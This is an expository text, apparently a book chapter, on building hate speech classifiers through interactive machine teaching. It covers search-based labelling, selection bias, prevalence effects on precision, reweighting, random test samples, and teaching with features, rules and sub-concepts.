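$$\text{SEARCH}(V) = (x, h^*(x)) \quad \text{with } h(x) \ne h^*(x) \text{ for every } h \in V$$

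Here *h*\* is the best available rule, and the person returns nothing if no such item exists. The person could be an editor who spots an obvious piece of hate speech that the current filter let through.

On the interval task, the learner starts with the rule "everything is negative" and makes a SEARCH request. Any mistake this rule makes must be a positive item, say 0.34. The learner then considers only intervals that contain 0.34 and finds the two ends by binary search. The number of labels needed after the search grows only with log(1/ε), whereas the blind search described earlier can require a number proportional to 1/ε. For a tolerated error of one in a million, that is 42 labels after the search instead of on the order of a million.

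The method also works when the positive items form several separate intervals, like different kinds of hate speech. Suppose the learner has found an interval from 0.30 to 0.40 but not a second one from 0.70 to 0.75. Every rule still in the version space classifies 0.72 as negative, so the person can return 0.72 as a positive example. This proves that no single interval is enough, and the learner starts searching over pairs of intervals. For a concept with *k* intervals, the basic algorithm makes at most *k* + log₂(1/ε) SEARCH requests, or about 13 for three intervals and an error of 0.001.

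These results assume that the person labels the returned item correctly, which is reasonable because the person can choose an obvious case. They also assume that when the person returns nothing, there is nothing to find. But a moderator who searches for an hour without finding a new kind of hate speech can't be sure that none exists. If the person overlooked 0.72, the learner could stop and misclassify the whole second interval.

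### What searchers leave out

*Selection bias* is the difference between the examples people choose and the cases a model will handle in use. It is hard to avoid in a search because people write queries with an idea of what the results should look like. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that a search based on a fixed word list misses every hateful expression that isn't on the list.

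The bias can also be hard to predict. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of searching for news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous, so "birth control" seems the better search term, but articles that use it turn out to be heavily skewed towards Catholic perspectives. If the researchers had known which articles were missing, they could have searched for those too.

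Silcock and Löwe tested whether active learning can repair a biased start. They used 39,565 social media comments, of which about 1.3% were hate speech aimed at a religious group. The first training set had 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 others. The learner then chose more comments to label, 100 at a time. Comments about other religions made up 63 of the 110 hateful ones in the test set.

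After training with uncertainty sampling, the classifier found only 2% of the hateful comments about other religions. Uncertainty-based strategies did worse on these comments than random sampling. The best strategy, *discriminative active learning*, found 55%. It trains a second model to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then selects for labelling the comments least like those already labelled. It doesn't use the classifier's predictions, so it can select comments that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Two variants that used the predictions to balance the classes found fewer of the hateful comments about other religions.

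This would not have been visible from F1, the usual overall score, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged items that are really positive) and *recall* (the share of positive items that the model flags). Discriminative active learning's F1 was not significantly different from the best strategy's. Precision stayed below 20% for every strategy, so none was good enough to use without human oversight.

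Starting with only one subgroup is an extreme case. On an easier task with news articles, almost every strategy recovered the omitted topic. A biased search is therefore not always harmful, but a team that doesn't know what is missing can't easily tell whether the bias is harmful in its case.

To broaden people's searches, Attenberg and Provost suggest directing them away from cases the model already recognises and towards unexplored parts of the class. Lin and colleagues tried something similar with workers who were rewriting sentences. They banned a word once workers had used it 20 times, so others had to think of something different. Both methods can add variety, but neither can show that a search is complete.

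### How a balanced test set misleads

If the test set comes from the same searches as the training set, it has the same gaps. Attenberg and Provost saw this when they used selected phrases to filter web pages before labelling them. The filters made positive pages easier to find, but they favoured certain kinds of page in both the training and the test data. In their experience, this bias was considerably worse than the bias from human searchers, because a fixed filter is less flexible.

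Suppose a filter catches 95% of the hate speech against Muslims and only 2% of the hate speech against other religions, and the two kinds of hate speech are in the same proportions as in Silcock and Löwe's test set. The filter catches about 42% of all the hateful comments. It would catch 95% of them in a test set that included only hate speech against Muslims.

A test set can also be misleading when no kind of case is missing, if it has the wrong proportion of positives. Suppose a filter has 95% *sensitivity* (another name for recall) and 95% *specificity*, the share of acceptable comments it correctly lets through. Its precision depends on the *prevalence* π, the share of all comments that are hateful:

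$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

| | Balanced test set | One hateful comment in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable comments | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Hateful comments flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 50 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% |

The filter is equally good in both columns, but in the second, about 98% of the comments it flags are acceptable. To reach 50% precision at that prevalence, it would need a specificity of about 99.9%. A team that knows the real prevalence can use the formula to correct the results of a balanced test, but not to correct for a kind of hate speech missing from the test, because the measured sensitivity is then wrong.

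In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the combined effect on real data. They drew 240,000 random tweets from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each one. On average, 0.7% were hateful. They tested publicly available detection models on these tweets and on existing academic datasets. The models' average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

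Lower prevalence alone would reduce this score, but the models also had trouble telling hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, which were far more common. The academic datasets also emphasised different targets from the random sample, where political groups were among the most common targets and accounted for 66% of the hateful tweets in German.

### Faster learning or unbiased estimates

While training a model, a team usually estimates its performance from the examples labelled so far. In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied how the choice of examples affects these estimates. They simulated a person labelling 200 Amazon reviews, ten at a time, and repeated each simulation 100 times. After every batch, they compared the cross-validation estimate from the labelled reviews with the model's actual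 performance on 10,000 other reviews.

When the task was to recognise book reviews, which made up 25% of the data, uncertainty sampling reached an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for random sampling. But its estimated F1 after 200 labels was more than 0.1 too low, as it was on two other tasks. A likely reason is that most of the labelled reviews were difficult ones near the decision boundary. A person who saw these estimates might give up on a model that was working well. Random sampling gave the least biased estimates.

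To study searching, Levonian and colleagues collected queries from five data scientists, such as "actor" and "IMDB" for film and television reviews. The simulated user began by searching until it had two positive examples. Searching made almost no difference on three of the tasks, but it helped on the rarest class, film and television, which made up about 6% of reviews. F1 for that class rose from 0.67 to 0.72 with uncertainty sampling, and from 0.26 to 0.34 with random sampling.

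These queries worked at least as well as balanced random draws like those in Attenberg and Provost's simulation, so the simulation may not have overstated how well people can search. But on both product-category tasks, the queries made early estimates of the model's performance too high. This bias shrank if later reviews were sampled at random, but could persist if the user kept searching.

Levonian and colleagues tested a compromise in which two of the ten reviews in each batch were chosen at random and only those two counted towards the estimate. This reduced the bias, but the estimates varied more because they used fewer reviews. A program simulated the user, so the study doesn't show how people would search or react to a misleading score.

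### Outcomes that past decisions hide

Selection bias in a training set is different from the *selective labels* problem, though the two are easy to confuse because the name resembles selective labelling. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if a judge releases that defendant. This outcome can't be observed for people who stay in jail, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants.

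An unlabelled comment is different because someone can still read it and give it a label. A website that wants to predict which comments would start a fight does face the selective labels problem, because it can't see what replies a comment would have drawn if moderators removed it before anyone replied.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called *contraction*, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and uses the model to choose which of them to detain, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. It then compares how many people failed to appear among those the model would release and among those the stricter judge released. This works only if the two judges see similar defendants.

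Standard corrections for selection bias often fail here. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that they can fail even if the records contain everything that influenced the decisions. For example, if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes for that kind of defendant on which to base a correction. The problem has become more common as organisations consider AI for decisions that people now make. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

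### Reweighting

If a team knows how likely each item was to get a label, it can correct for selection bias by giving more weight to the less likely ones. An item with probability *p* of selection gets a weight of 1/*p*. To estimate the share of hateful comments in an archive of *N* comments, the team calculates

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{z_i}{p_i}$$

where *S* is the set of labelled comments, and *z* is 1 for a hateful comment and 0 for an acceptable one. Each comment gets into the sum with probability *p* and then counts 1/*p* times, so on average it counts exactly once.

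Suppose a team labels half of the comments that contain a slur and 1% of the rest, choosing at random within each group.

| | In the archive | Labelled | Found hateful | Weight | Estimated hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a slur | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| Without a slur | 99,000 | 990 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Hateful comments make up 27.5% of the labelled comments, but the weighted estimate for the archive is 1.8%. The weights also show that more than half of the hateful comments in the archive contain no slur, although only 10 of the 410 hateful comments that the team found contain none.

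Large weights make the result less stable. Here, one more hateful comment without a slur would add 100 to the estimate. Large weights can also make training less stable. In an experiment with artificial data, van Tulder and Loog found that a single unusual item with a large weight often destabilized a classifier.

The team can do this calculation because it drew comments at random with known probabilities. When a moderator searches for a few insults and picks results that look instructive, nobody knows how likely each comment was to be picked. If the team assumed a probability of 10% for the second group when it was really 1%, it would estimate 100 hateful comments there instead of 1,000. If the moderator would never have thought of a certain kind of comment, its probability is zero, and weighting can't make up for its absence from the sample.

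The team could try to estimate the probability that each positive item gets picked, which *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* calls the item's *propensity score*. In the survey's example, a patient's chance of seeing a doctor depends on their income and the severity of their symptoms. For a search, the score would have to account for what came to the moderator's mind and what they noticed on the screen. As Sporring points out about people who correct images, a record of what the system displayed doesn't show what the person paid attention to.

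A program can search without creating this problem. The method of Hartford and colleagues starts with one example sentence from a dictionary and looks for similar sentences in a large collection. It draws them at random, with a higher probability for closer matches, and records each probability. This lets it find rare meanings of a word and still estimate their frequency without bias. It stops looking for a meaning when the estimate shows that the meaning is almost certainly too rare to matter. But someone must first provide an example of each meaning.

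Even with known probabilities, reweighting doesn't always improve training. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, developed weights that remove the bias of active learning from estimates of a model's error. They found that the bias can help a model generalise by making it less likely to fit its training examples too closely. Van Tulder and Loog add that weights cannot restore detail. If a sample has only three comments of some kind, heavier weights make those three count for more but don't show what other comments of that kind are like. Levonian and colleagues tried an active learning method with built-in corrections, but it performed no better than random sampling after a few hundred labels or fewer.

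### A separate random test sample

A team can avoid modelling the moderator's choices by using searches only to find training examples. For testing, it draws comments at random from those the filter will process in use, labels all of them, and keeps them out of training. Every comment has the same known probability of selection, so the sampling doesn't systematically exclude any kind of hate speech. Levonian and colleagues similarly recommend that people who want reliable estimates label a random evaluation set, either before active learning starts or later in the process.

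The main drawback is the number of comments the team has to label. If one comment in 1,000 is hateful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten hateful ones. A filter that catches nine of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. To measure a sensitivity of 95% to within five percentage points, the team needs about 73 hateful comments, which means labelling about 73,000 comments. Measuring precision takes far fewer labels because the team can sample from the comments the filter flags. By labelling 1,000 of those, the team could estimate the precision of the filter in the earlier table at between 1% and 3%.

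Small gaps are also easy to miss. Suppose one kind of insult makes up a tenth of the hateful comments, or one in 10,000 of all comments. The team would have to label about 30,000 random comments to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) describes a way to reduce the number of labels needed to evaluate classes as rare as one in a million. The method uses a model to predict which items will be most informative for the evaluation, samples those more often, and adjusts the sampling probabilities as labels come in. Because these probabilities are known, reweighting can correct for the uneven sampling. For the same number of labels, the method's estimates had smaller errors on average than those of earlier methods. However, if the model confidently classifies a certain kind of insult as acceptable, the method may rarely sample it. The estimate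 can then look stable until one such comment is sampled and given a very large weight.

A random sample also depends on accurate labels. If the labellers wrongly mark 1% of acceptable comments as hateful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 false positives and only ten comments that are actually hateful. This is one reason to have three people label each comment, as Tonneau and colleagues did, although it triples the work.

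The sample also goes out of date, since one from September 2022 contains no insults that people invented later. If a moderator reads the filter's mistakes on the test sample and then searches for similar comments to train on, the filter will improve on exactly those kinds of mistakes. The team then needs a new random sample to measure how well the filter handles other comments.

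## Teaching with features, rules and sub-concepts as well as labels

A label gives the learner the answer for one item but not the reason. For example, a moderator may mark ten comments as acceptable because they quote a slur, hoping to teach an exception for quotation. If those ten comments happen to be long, the learner may conclude that long comments are acceptable. Interactive machine teaching also lets people state their reasons, as features, rules and sub-concepts. In simulations, a good rule teaches the learner as much as several labels, but people often struggle to think of good features themselves.

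### Five channels from teacher to learner

Simard and colleagues list five ways for a teacher to pass knowledge to a learner.

| Channel | What the teacher provides | Example for a hate speech filter |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A choice of which items to look at | Searching for comments that contain a new coded insult |
| Labels | The answer for one item | "This comment is hateful" |
| Schema | Relationships between concepts | "Every threat against a religious group is hate speech" |
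| Features | A property that the learner can compute for any item | The number of words from a list of slurs |
| Decomposition | A simpler concept, taught separately | A small classifier for "quotes another person" |

Selection can turn up cases the teacher hadn't thought of. In one example, a teacher training a classifier to recognize recipe pages searches for "source of proteins" and discovers recipes that use insects. The teacher can also combine a search with the model's scores, such as by looking for pages about protein that the current model rates as unlikely to be recipes.

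A schema reduces the number of labels a teacher has to give, because one label can imply others. If the teacher says that every page about tennis is about sport, each tennis label also counts as a sport label. If the teacher later decides that golf is not a sport, changing the relationship between golf and sport updates all the labels it implied. The same applies to the gardening classifier described earlier, where the person changed their mind about botanical gardens.

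Engineers write features as templates, and the teacher fills in the details. A template might compute log(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of words in a document that appear on a list. To classify articles about cars, the teacher would supply a list of car brands. The teacher can judge a feature by thinking about documents in general, not only those in the training set. To identify recipes, a person would choose the word "recipe" over "the", even if "the" happened to fit the training examples better. Simard and colleagues argue that features chosen this way are immune to *overfitting*, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training examples that don't hold for other items.

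In decomposition, each sub-concept has its own examples, labels and features, and its output becomes a feature of the larger model. Simard and colleagues consider decomposition the highest form of knowledge a teacher can provide. They also say people have to learn to do it, as programmers learn to split a program into functions.

### The teaching loop

The five channels come together in a loop, which Simard and colleagues present as one possible process among several:

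1. The teacher explores the pool, finds an item that the current model gets wrong, and adds it to the training set with the right label.
2. The system retrains the model. If the model now fits every label in the training set, the teacher goes back to the first step, or stops if the model is good enough.
3. If the model still gets a training example wrong, the teacher checks whether a wrong label is the cause, and corrects it if so.
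4. If the labels are right, the learner is missing something. The teacher adds or edits a feature, teaches a sub-concept or changes the schema, and the system retrains.

The third step considers only two causes, a wrong label or a missing feature. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, proves that these are the only two if the learner is *consistent*, meaning that it fits every training label whenever any rule available to it can do so. If a consistent learner gets a training example wrong, then no available rule fits all the labels. Either at least one label is wrong, or all the labels are right and the learner needs a new feature or a wider range of rules. Meek calls this second case a *representation error*.

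Ordinary logistic regression, which computes a label's probability from a weighted sum of features, is consistent. It is not consistent if it penalises large weights, as the ridge regression learner described earlier does. The penalty can then cause errors, which the teacher can check for by retraining with a smaller penalty.

Suppose a training set has one comment labelled hateful and one labelled acceptable, and the learner has no feature on which they differ. One of the labels may be wrong, or the comments may differ in a way that nobody has yet described to the learner. A program can't tell which is the cause, so someone who knows the concept has to decide. To make this easier, Meek suggests showing the teacher the smallest group of training examples that the learner can't fit. For a consistent learner that adds up weighted features, this group has at most two more examples than there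 are features.

The teacher adds a feature only when one is needed to fix a training error. Meek, Simard and Zhu (2016) call this *error-driven featuring* in *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels*. They find that unneeded features can greatly increase the effort of teaching a flexible learner, such as one that copies the label of the most similar training example. A linear learner limits this risk. Their analysis assumes that the teacher knows the concept, the learner and all the items, and that every feature is equally easy to define.

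### The XOR example

The fourth step is easiest to see with *exclusive or* (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Simard and colleagues use it in abstract form, but restaurant reviews provide a simple example. Suppose the concept is "complaint" and the learner has two features. *A* is 1 if the review contains "not", and *B* is 1 if it contains "bad". "The food was bad" and "the food was not good" are complaints, while "the food was good" and "the food was not bad" are not.

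A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and predicts a complaint if the total is above zero. To get all four reviews right, it would need

$$b < 0, \qquad w_A + b > 0, \qquad w_B + b > 0, \qquad w_A + w_B + b < 0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_A + w_B + 2b > 0$. Adding the first and the last gives $w_A + w_B + 2b < 0$. They can't both be true, so no weights work, and more labelled reviews of these four kinds won't help.

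The teacher checks the four labels, finds them correct, and adds the sub-concept "*A* and *B*", which is true of reviews that contain both words. A linear model can now use the score

$$A + B - 2(A \text{ and } B) - 0.5$$

| Review | *A* ("not") | *B* ("bad") | *A* and *B* | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food was good | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | Not a complaint |
| The food was bad | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Complaint |
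| The food was not good | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Complaint |
| The food was not bad | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | Not a complaint |

A linear model can learn the sub-concept from labelled examples, so the teacher doesn't have to program it. The model can represent the sub-concept because *A* + *B* − 1.5 is above zero only when both words are present. The example also reaches Meek's limit. With two features, the smallest group of reviews that the learner can't fit has four, since a linear model can fit any three of them.

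### Teaching as a kind of programming

Simard and colleagues compare this process to writing software. The teacher's labels, features and schema are like source code, and the learning algorithm is like a compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run. The teacher edits the labels or features, retrains the model and tests it, much as a programmer edits, compiles and tests code. They also want teachers to keep these edits under version control, as programmers do.

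To show what decomposition contributes, Simard and colleagues asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write the game Tetris, and whether they could do it in a month. All said they could write it, and their answers about the deadline ranged from "I think so" to asking why it would take more than two days. They also asked a handful of machine-learning experts whether they could teach a computer to recognise kitchen utensils in a month, and most were much less sure. Nobody could check every possible Tetris screen, but engineers know how to split the game into parts, such as scoring and moving the pieces, and test each part. Simard and colleagues hope that decomposition will make the time needed to teach a concept similarly predictable. The anecdote doesn't show that it will, because people can state the rules of Tetris in full, whereas the loop is meant for concepts whose rules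 they can't fully state.

The comparison also explains why they dismiss uncertainty sampling as "trivial and uninteresting". In their loop, an example should give the teacher an idea for a new feature or sub-concept, and they think ambiguous examples rarely do. With the restaurant reviews, for example, if the training set has equal numbers of the four kinds of review, a logistic regression model with only the two original features gives every review a 50% chance of being a complaint. Uncertainty sampling then can't rank the reviews, and the scores don't show that the combination "not bad" matters. A person who compares a wrongly classified "not bad" review with a "bad" one can see the difference at once.

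Microsoft had already built tools on similar ideas, such as the *Platform for Interactive Concept Learning (PICL)* (2015), which was meant to let people with no expertise in machine learning build classifiers. In 2020, Ramos and colleagues based interactive machine teaching on abilities people already use when they teach each other, and argued that it produces models people can understand and debug. *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples* (2023) describes the teacher's work as planning what to teach, explaining relevant knowledge, and reviewing what the learner has learned.

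### How experts and novices taught

In *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos studied how people use the loop. They built a tool called MATE, in which people label documents and define features as lists of keywords. It offers six ways to get the next document, including keyword search, random choice and uncertainty sampling.

The researchers first watched six experts from the group that had developed the method. Each had 35 minutes to build a classifier for articles about films and television from a pool of 90,000 news articles and blog posts. On average, they gave 69 labels and defined seven features. Their work fell into four phases:

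- In the *cold start* phase, most experts found positive examples by keyword search, and some then used random documents as a source of negatives. They also defined a few rough features.
- In the *boundary* phase, they used uncertainty sampling to separate positives from negatives more clearly.
- In the *challenge* phase, they tried to break the model by switching between ways of finding documents and looking for mistakes.
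- In the *testing* phase, they took a batch of documents that the model predicted to be positive and counted how many it had got right. Only one expert did this, and the others said they had skipped it for lack of time.

All six experts used uncertainty sampling, although Simard and colleagues rate it poorly in their paper. They used it to refine a model that already had some examples and features, which is also when it works best in ordinary active learning.

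The experts also regularly fixed mistakes by adding features. If the model wrongly flagged a White House press release as an article about films, they might add a feature for politics, to explain why the label was negative. If it missed an article about film studios, they added a feature for studios. Some then checked a new feature by looking at other documents that contained its keywords. None of them fixed every training error immediately, and they generally tolerated errors on up to about a fifth of their labels.

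Wall and colleagues turned these habits into 12 on-screen tips, such as a suggestion to label ten positive examples found by keyword search. They then gave 24 novices about 15 minutes of training videos, a quiz and a short practice session. Each novice had 45 minutes to build a classifier for articles about travel. Some worked without the tips, while others got them from a researcher who followed fixed rules for sending them. Three more experts did the same task without tips.

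| | Median F1 | Median mental demand (1 = low, 7 = high) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.29 | 5 |
| Novices with tips | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| Novices without tips | 0.22 | 5 |

Neither difference between the two groups of novices was statistically significant. Wall and colleagues conclude that novices can build models "not far behind" those of experts. The novices' median scores were about 76% and 82% of the experts', but there were only three experts, and even their models were poor. An F1 of 0.29 could mean, for example, that 29% of the flagged articles were about travel and that the model found 29% of all travel articles. The study shows that novices can learn to use the loop in an hour or so, but not that they could go on to build a good classifier, or that the experts' lead would stay this small if everyone had more time.

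Many novices struggled to come up with good features, and those who defined more features tended to have worse models (a correlation of −0.47). Wall and colleagues think overfitting is the likely cause, though people with poor models may also have added more features to try to fix them. If overfitting is the cause, it contradicts the claim that teachers' features are immune to overfitting, which assumes that people think of features independently of the training set. In the teaching loop, people add features to fix errors on particular training examples, and a keyword that fixes the error on one article may cause errors on many others.

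### One rule compared with one label

A rule assigns a label to every item that matches a pattern and leaves other items alone. For example, a rule might mark as spam any text message that contains a web address and asks for donations. If it matches 100 unlabelled messages and 90 of them are spam, it provides 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones. Labelling a message by hand provides only one label, but that label is usually correct.

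*Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) compared labelling rules with labelling individual items, using a system called INTERVAL that suggests rules so that people don't have to invent them. After a person labels an item, the system looks for patterns in it, such as words, names or a language model's answer to a prompt like "this message is about ___". It keeps patterns that match at least 100 unlabelled items and predict the correct label for at least 75% of the labelled items they match. The person then accepts or rejects the best one as a rule. The accepted rules together label the unlabelled items they match, and a classifier trains on these labels and the person's own.

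In one example, a person labels an article about India's prime minister as world news. The system proposes three rules for world news, based on the phrase "prime minister", the topic "politics" and the word "international". The person accepts the first two but rejects the third because "international" is also common in business news.

The researchers tested the system on six datasets, starting with 20 labelled items per class. The table compares the best active learning method, given 100 more labels, with INTERVAL, given 50 more labels and 50 answers about rules. F1 ranges from 0 to 100. The last column gives the maximum effort of judging a rule, measured in labels, at which INTERVAL still did at least as well as active learning for the same total effort.

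| Dataset | Task | F1, labels only | F1, labels and rules | Highest cost of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | Spam | 85.3 | 91.4 | 4 labels |
| Text messages | Spam | 89.9 | 94.8 | 4 labels |
| IMDB film reviews | Positive or negative | 67.6 | 79.3 | 8 labels |
| Yelp reviews | Positive or negative | 81.2 | 86.2 | 9 labels |
| TREC questions | Type of question | 61.4 | 66.6 | 2 labels |
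| AG News | Topic | 71.4 | 78.8 | 4 labels |

The average F1 was 76.1 with labels only and 82.8 with labels and rules. INTERVAL reached 76.2 with only ten answers. The last column means that if judging a rule about YouTube comments takes as long as labelling four comments, about 20 labels and 20 rules are worth at least as much as 100 labels.

Labels were still useful alongside rules. The average F1 was 78.2 when the system asked only about rules. Asking about up to two rules per item instead of one barely helped, and asking about up to five was slightly worse, because the extra rules were often inaccurate or repeated what others covered. A separate analysis of rules experts had written in advance found that precision mattered more than coverage on all six datasets, so a rule that is right about a few items is usually better than one that covers many but is often wrong.

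But a program judged the rules in these experiments, not a person. It used hidden labels to check each rule, and accepted the rule if it was right about a large enough share of the items it matched. A person would have to estimate this share, and might not notice how often "international" appears in business news. The last column shows how long people could take to judge a rule before rules stopped being worthwhile, not how long they actually take.

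INTERVAL proposes the rules itself, so people also avoid the task that gave Wall and colleagues' novices the most trouble. When Karamanolakis and colleagues used only rules that experts had written in advance (5 to 73 per dataset), the average F1 was 76.8, about the same as with 100 extra labels. Each did better on three of the six datasets. Most of INTERVAL's advantage may therefore come from having people check rules instead of writing them.

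### Naming the feature that separates two items

In *discriminative feature feedback*, the teacher names a feature only when the learner makes a mistake. The learner predicts a label for each new item and gives an earlier item with that label as its reason. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and names a feature that is true of the new item but not of the earlier one. For example, the learner might call a horse a zebra and point to an earlier picture of a zebra. The teacher replies that the new animal is a horse, because it has no stripes.

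Earlier theory covered only concepts made up of a small number of groups, where a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, extend it to any set of possible teachers. They define a teacher as a rule for labelling items together with a rule for which feature to name for each pair. They also define a number, the *DFF dimension*, that equals the most mistakes the best possible learner can make before it has learned the concept. (This applies to learners that don't make random choices.)

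Naming features can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose comments have 1,024 yes-or-no features, any combination can occur, and a single unknown feature determines the label. A learner given only the correct labels can make ten mistakes. In the worst case, each new comment has half of the remaining candidate features, so its label rules out only half of the candidates, and the learner's prediction can be wrong every time.

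With feature feedback, the learner can start by predicting "acceptable" for every comment, giving as its reason an acceptable comment that has none of the features. After the first mistake, the teacher names the feature that makes the new comment hateful, and the learner makes no more mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues prove this for an infinite list of features, where a learner that sees only labels can go on making mistakes forever.

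This result depends on the teacher naming the feature that determines the label. Two comments usually differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the label. In the extreme case, the teacher might say only that the new comment is a different comment. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that the learner then makes as many mistakes as it would with labels alone.

Feature feedback can also be more fragile. If the DFF dimension is *d* and the teacher gives a wrong label or feature in up to *k* rounds, a simple learner makes at most

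$$(k+1)\,d + k$$

mistakes. For *d* = 10, this is 10 with a perfect teacher and 65 with five wrong answers. For some sets of teachers, no learner can do much better, and the lower limit in this example is 53. With labels alone, each additional wrong answer eventually costs only about one more mistake.

The proof uses a concept for which each explanation is useless by itself. Several together identify the rule, but only if they all refer to the same earlier item. If the teacher labelled that item wrongly, all the explanations that refer to it are useless, and the learner can't detect this until it has collected them. This is an artificial worst case, and errors do less harm for some other concepts. Still, a system that relies on explanations needs a way to recover from bad ones.

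### Whether people can name useful features

People give plenty of reasons when they can express themselves freely. The 2019 workshop paper *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, by Ramos, Ng and colleagues, describes 20 people who taught an imaginary system, played by researchers, to recognise documents about business or food. The participants offered rules ("look at the title first"), lists of words and ratings of how strongly each word should count.

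However, many people believed that a feature was useful only if it belonged to a single label, and some rejected "money" as too general. A learner that adds up evidence could still use it. If 60% of business documents and 20% of food documents mention money, a mention triples the odds that a document is about business rather than food. People who look only for exclusive features may leave out many that would help.

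Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues (2020), in *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models*, asked 12 people to explain to an imaginary system how to find something in a picture, such as a person playing tennis. People began with the typical case, someone holding a racket and hitting a ball, and added exceptions only after they saw pictures that didn't fit. This supports the order of the teaching loop, in which an error prompts the teacher to think of a feature. But the "system" in both studies was a researcher who could understand ordinary speech, so neither shows whether a real learner would have benefited from the explanations.

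### Whether the features are sufficient

The loop works only if the teacher can build every concept from the available features and sub-concepts. Simard and colleagues call this *feature completeness* and hold the tool's designers responsible for it. If a person can see a meaningful difference between two documents, the tool must let them express it.

It is hard to make a tool that is easy to use and also complete, meaning that teachers could in principle use it to teach any concept. MATE allows only lists of keywords, and the experts sometimes found documents that they couldn't explain with keywords. They marked these "decide later", which kept them out of the training set. The experts could then carry on, but a hate speech filter will still have to deal with such comments once it is in use. A tool could instead let teachers write any program as a feature. That would make it complete, but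 as Simard and colleagues point out, the teachers would then have to be engineers. Even with a complete tool, a concept may need so many sub-concepts that nobody has time to teach them all.

### Whether the result holds for any deployment data

Simard and colleagues also expect a successfully taught model to work on whatever mix of items it is used on, just as a program that sorts numbers works on any list. If so, selection bias from people choosing training examples by searching would be much less of a concern. They assume that the features are complete and that the pool contains every important kind of item.

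A model that classifies every possible item correctly is accurate on any mix of items, but the teaching loop rarely produces such a model. Simard and colleagues suggest that a teacher might stop after a set amount of time. Any remaining errors then affect some mixes more than others. Suppose a filter misclassifies 30% of comments that quote a slur and 1% of all others. If 1% of comments quote a slur, its overall error rate is 1.3%. If a news story raises that share to 20%, the error rate rises to 6.8%.

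The teacher also has to find errors before fixing them, and Simard and colleagues leave open how to find them well and how to measure when the model is good enough. A complete set of features lets the teacher describe an unfamiliar kind of hate speech, but doesn't help them realise that it exists. The loop therefore still needs the separate random test sample described earlier.

### Whether pretrained models make features unnecessary

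One objection to teaching features is that modern models learn their own. A neural network can learn the XOR concept from examples without anyone defining "*A* and *B*", and a pretrained language model already distinguishes "not bad" from "bad". *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) turned the rows of a table into *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. A simple classifier that copies the labels of the most similar examples did significantly better with these embeddings than with the original table, without anyone adding features.

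Language models can also write features that people can read. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a system in which one prompt produces 90 feature definitions. One of them rates how substantive a review is, from "very detailed" to "barely substantive". A cheaper model then applies each definition to every row, which takes about 30 minutes for 80,000 rows. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) has language models restate each case according to a rubric, then trains logistic regression on embeddings of the result. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), the model writes features as short programs. A good feature can help a simple model a great deal. In chess, a very small decision tree can predict the winner much better than chance using only the difference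 in value between the two players' pieces.

*Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) found that language models could extract facts stated in a problem but did much worse on features that required even a little calculation. However, the models' internal representations were about as useful as hand-built features for choosing an algorithm to solve the problem.

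These results weaken the case for having people write lists of keywords. They also affect the teaching loop, which relies on training errors to reveal wrong labels. A large network can often memorise its whole training set, including the wrong labels, which leaves no training errors to investigate. The teacher has to look for the network's mistakes on new items instead.

Simard and colleagues anticipated part of the objection in 2017. They accept that large networks work very well where labelled data is abundant, and say that teaching can be combined with them. But they worry that a network trained on general data learns what is common in that data, so it may ignore or misread rare misspellings that matter in one field. Models have improved greatly since then, and a current one would recognise many of those misspellings. Sultanum and colleagues add that reusing a pretrained network reduces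 the number of labels needed but can leave people unable to see why it makes a mistake or how to fix it.

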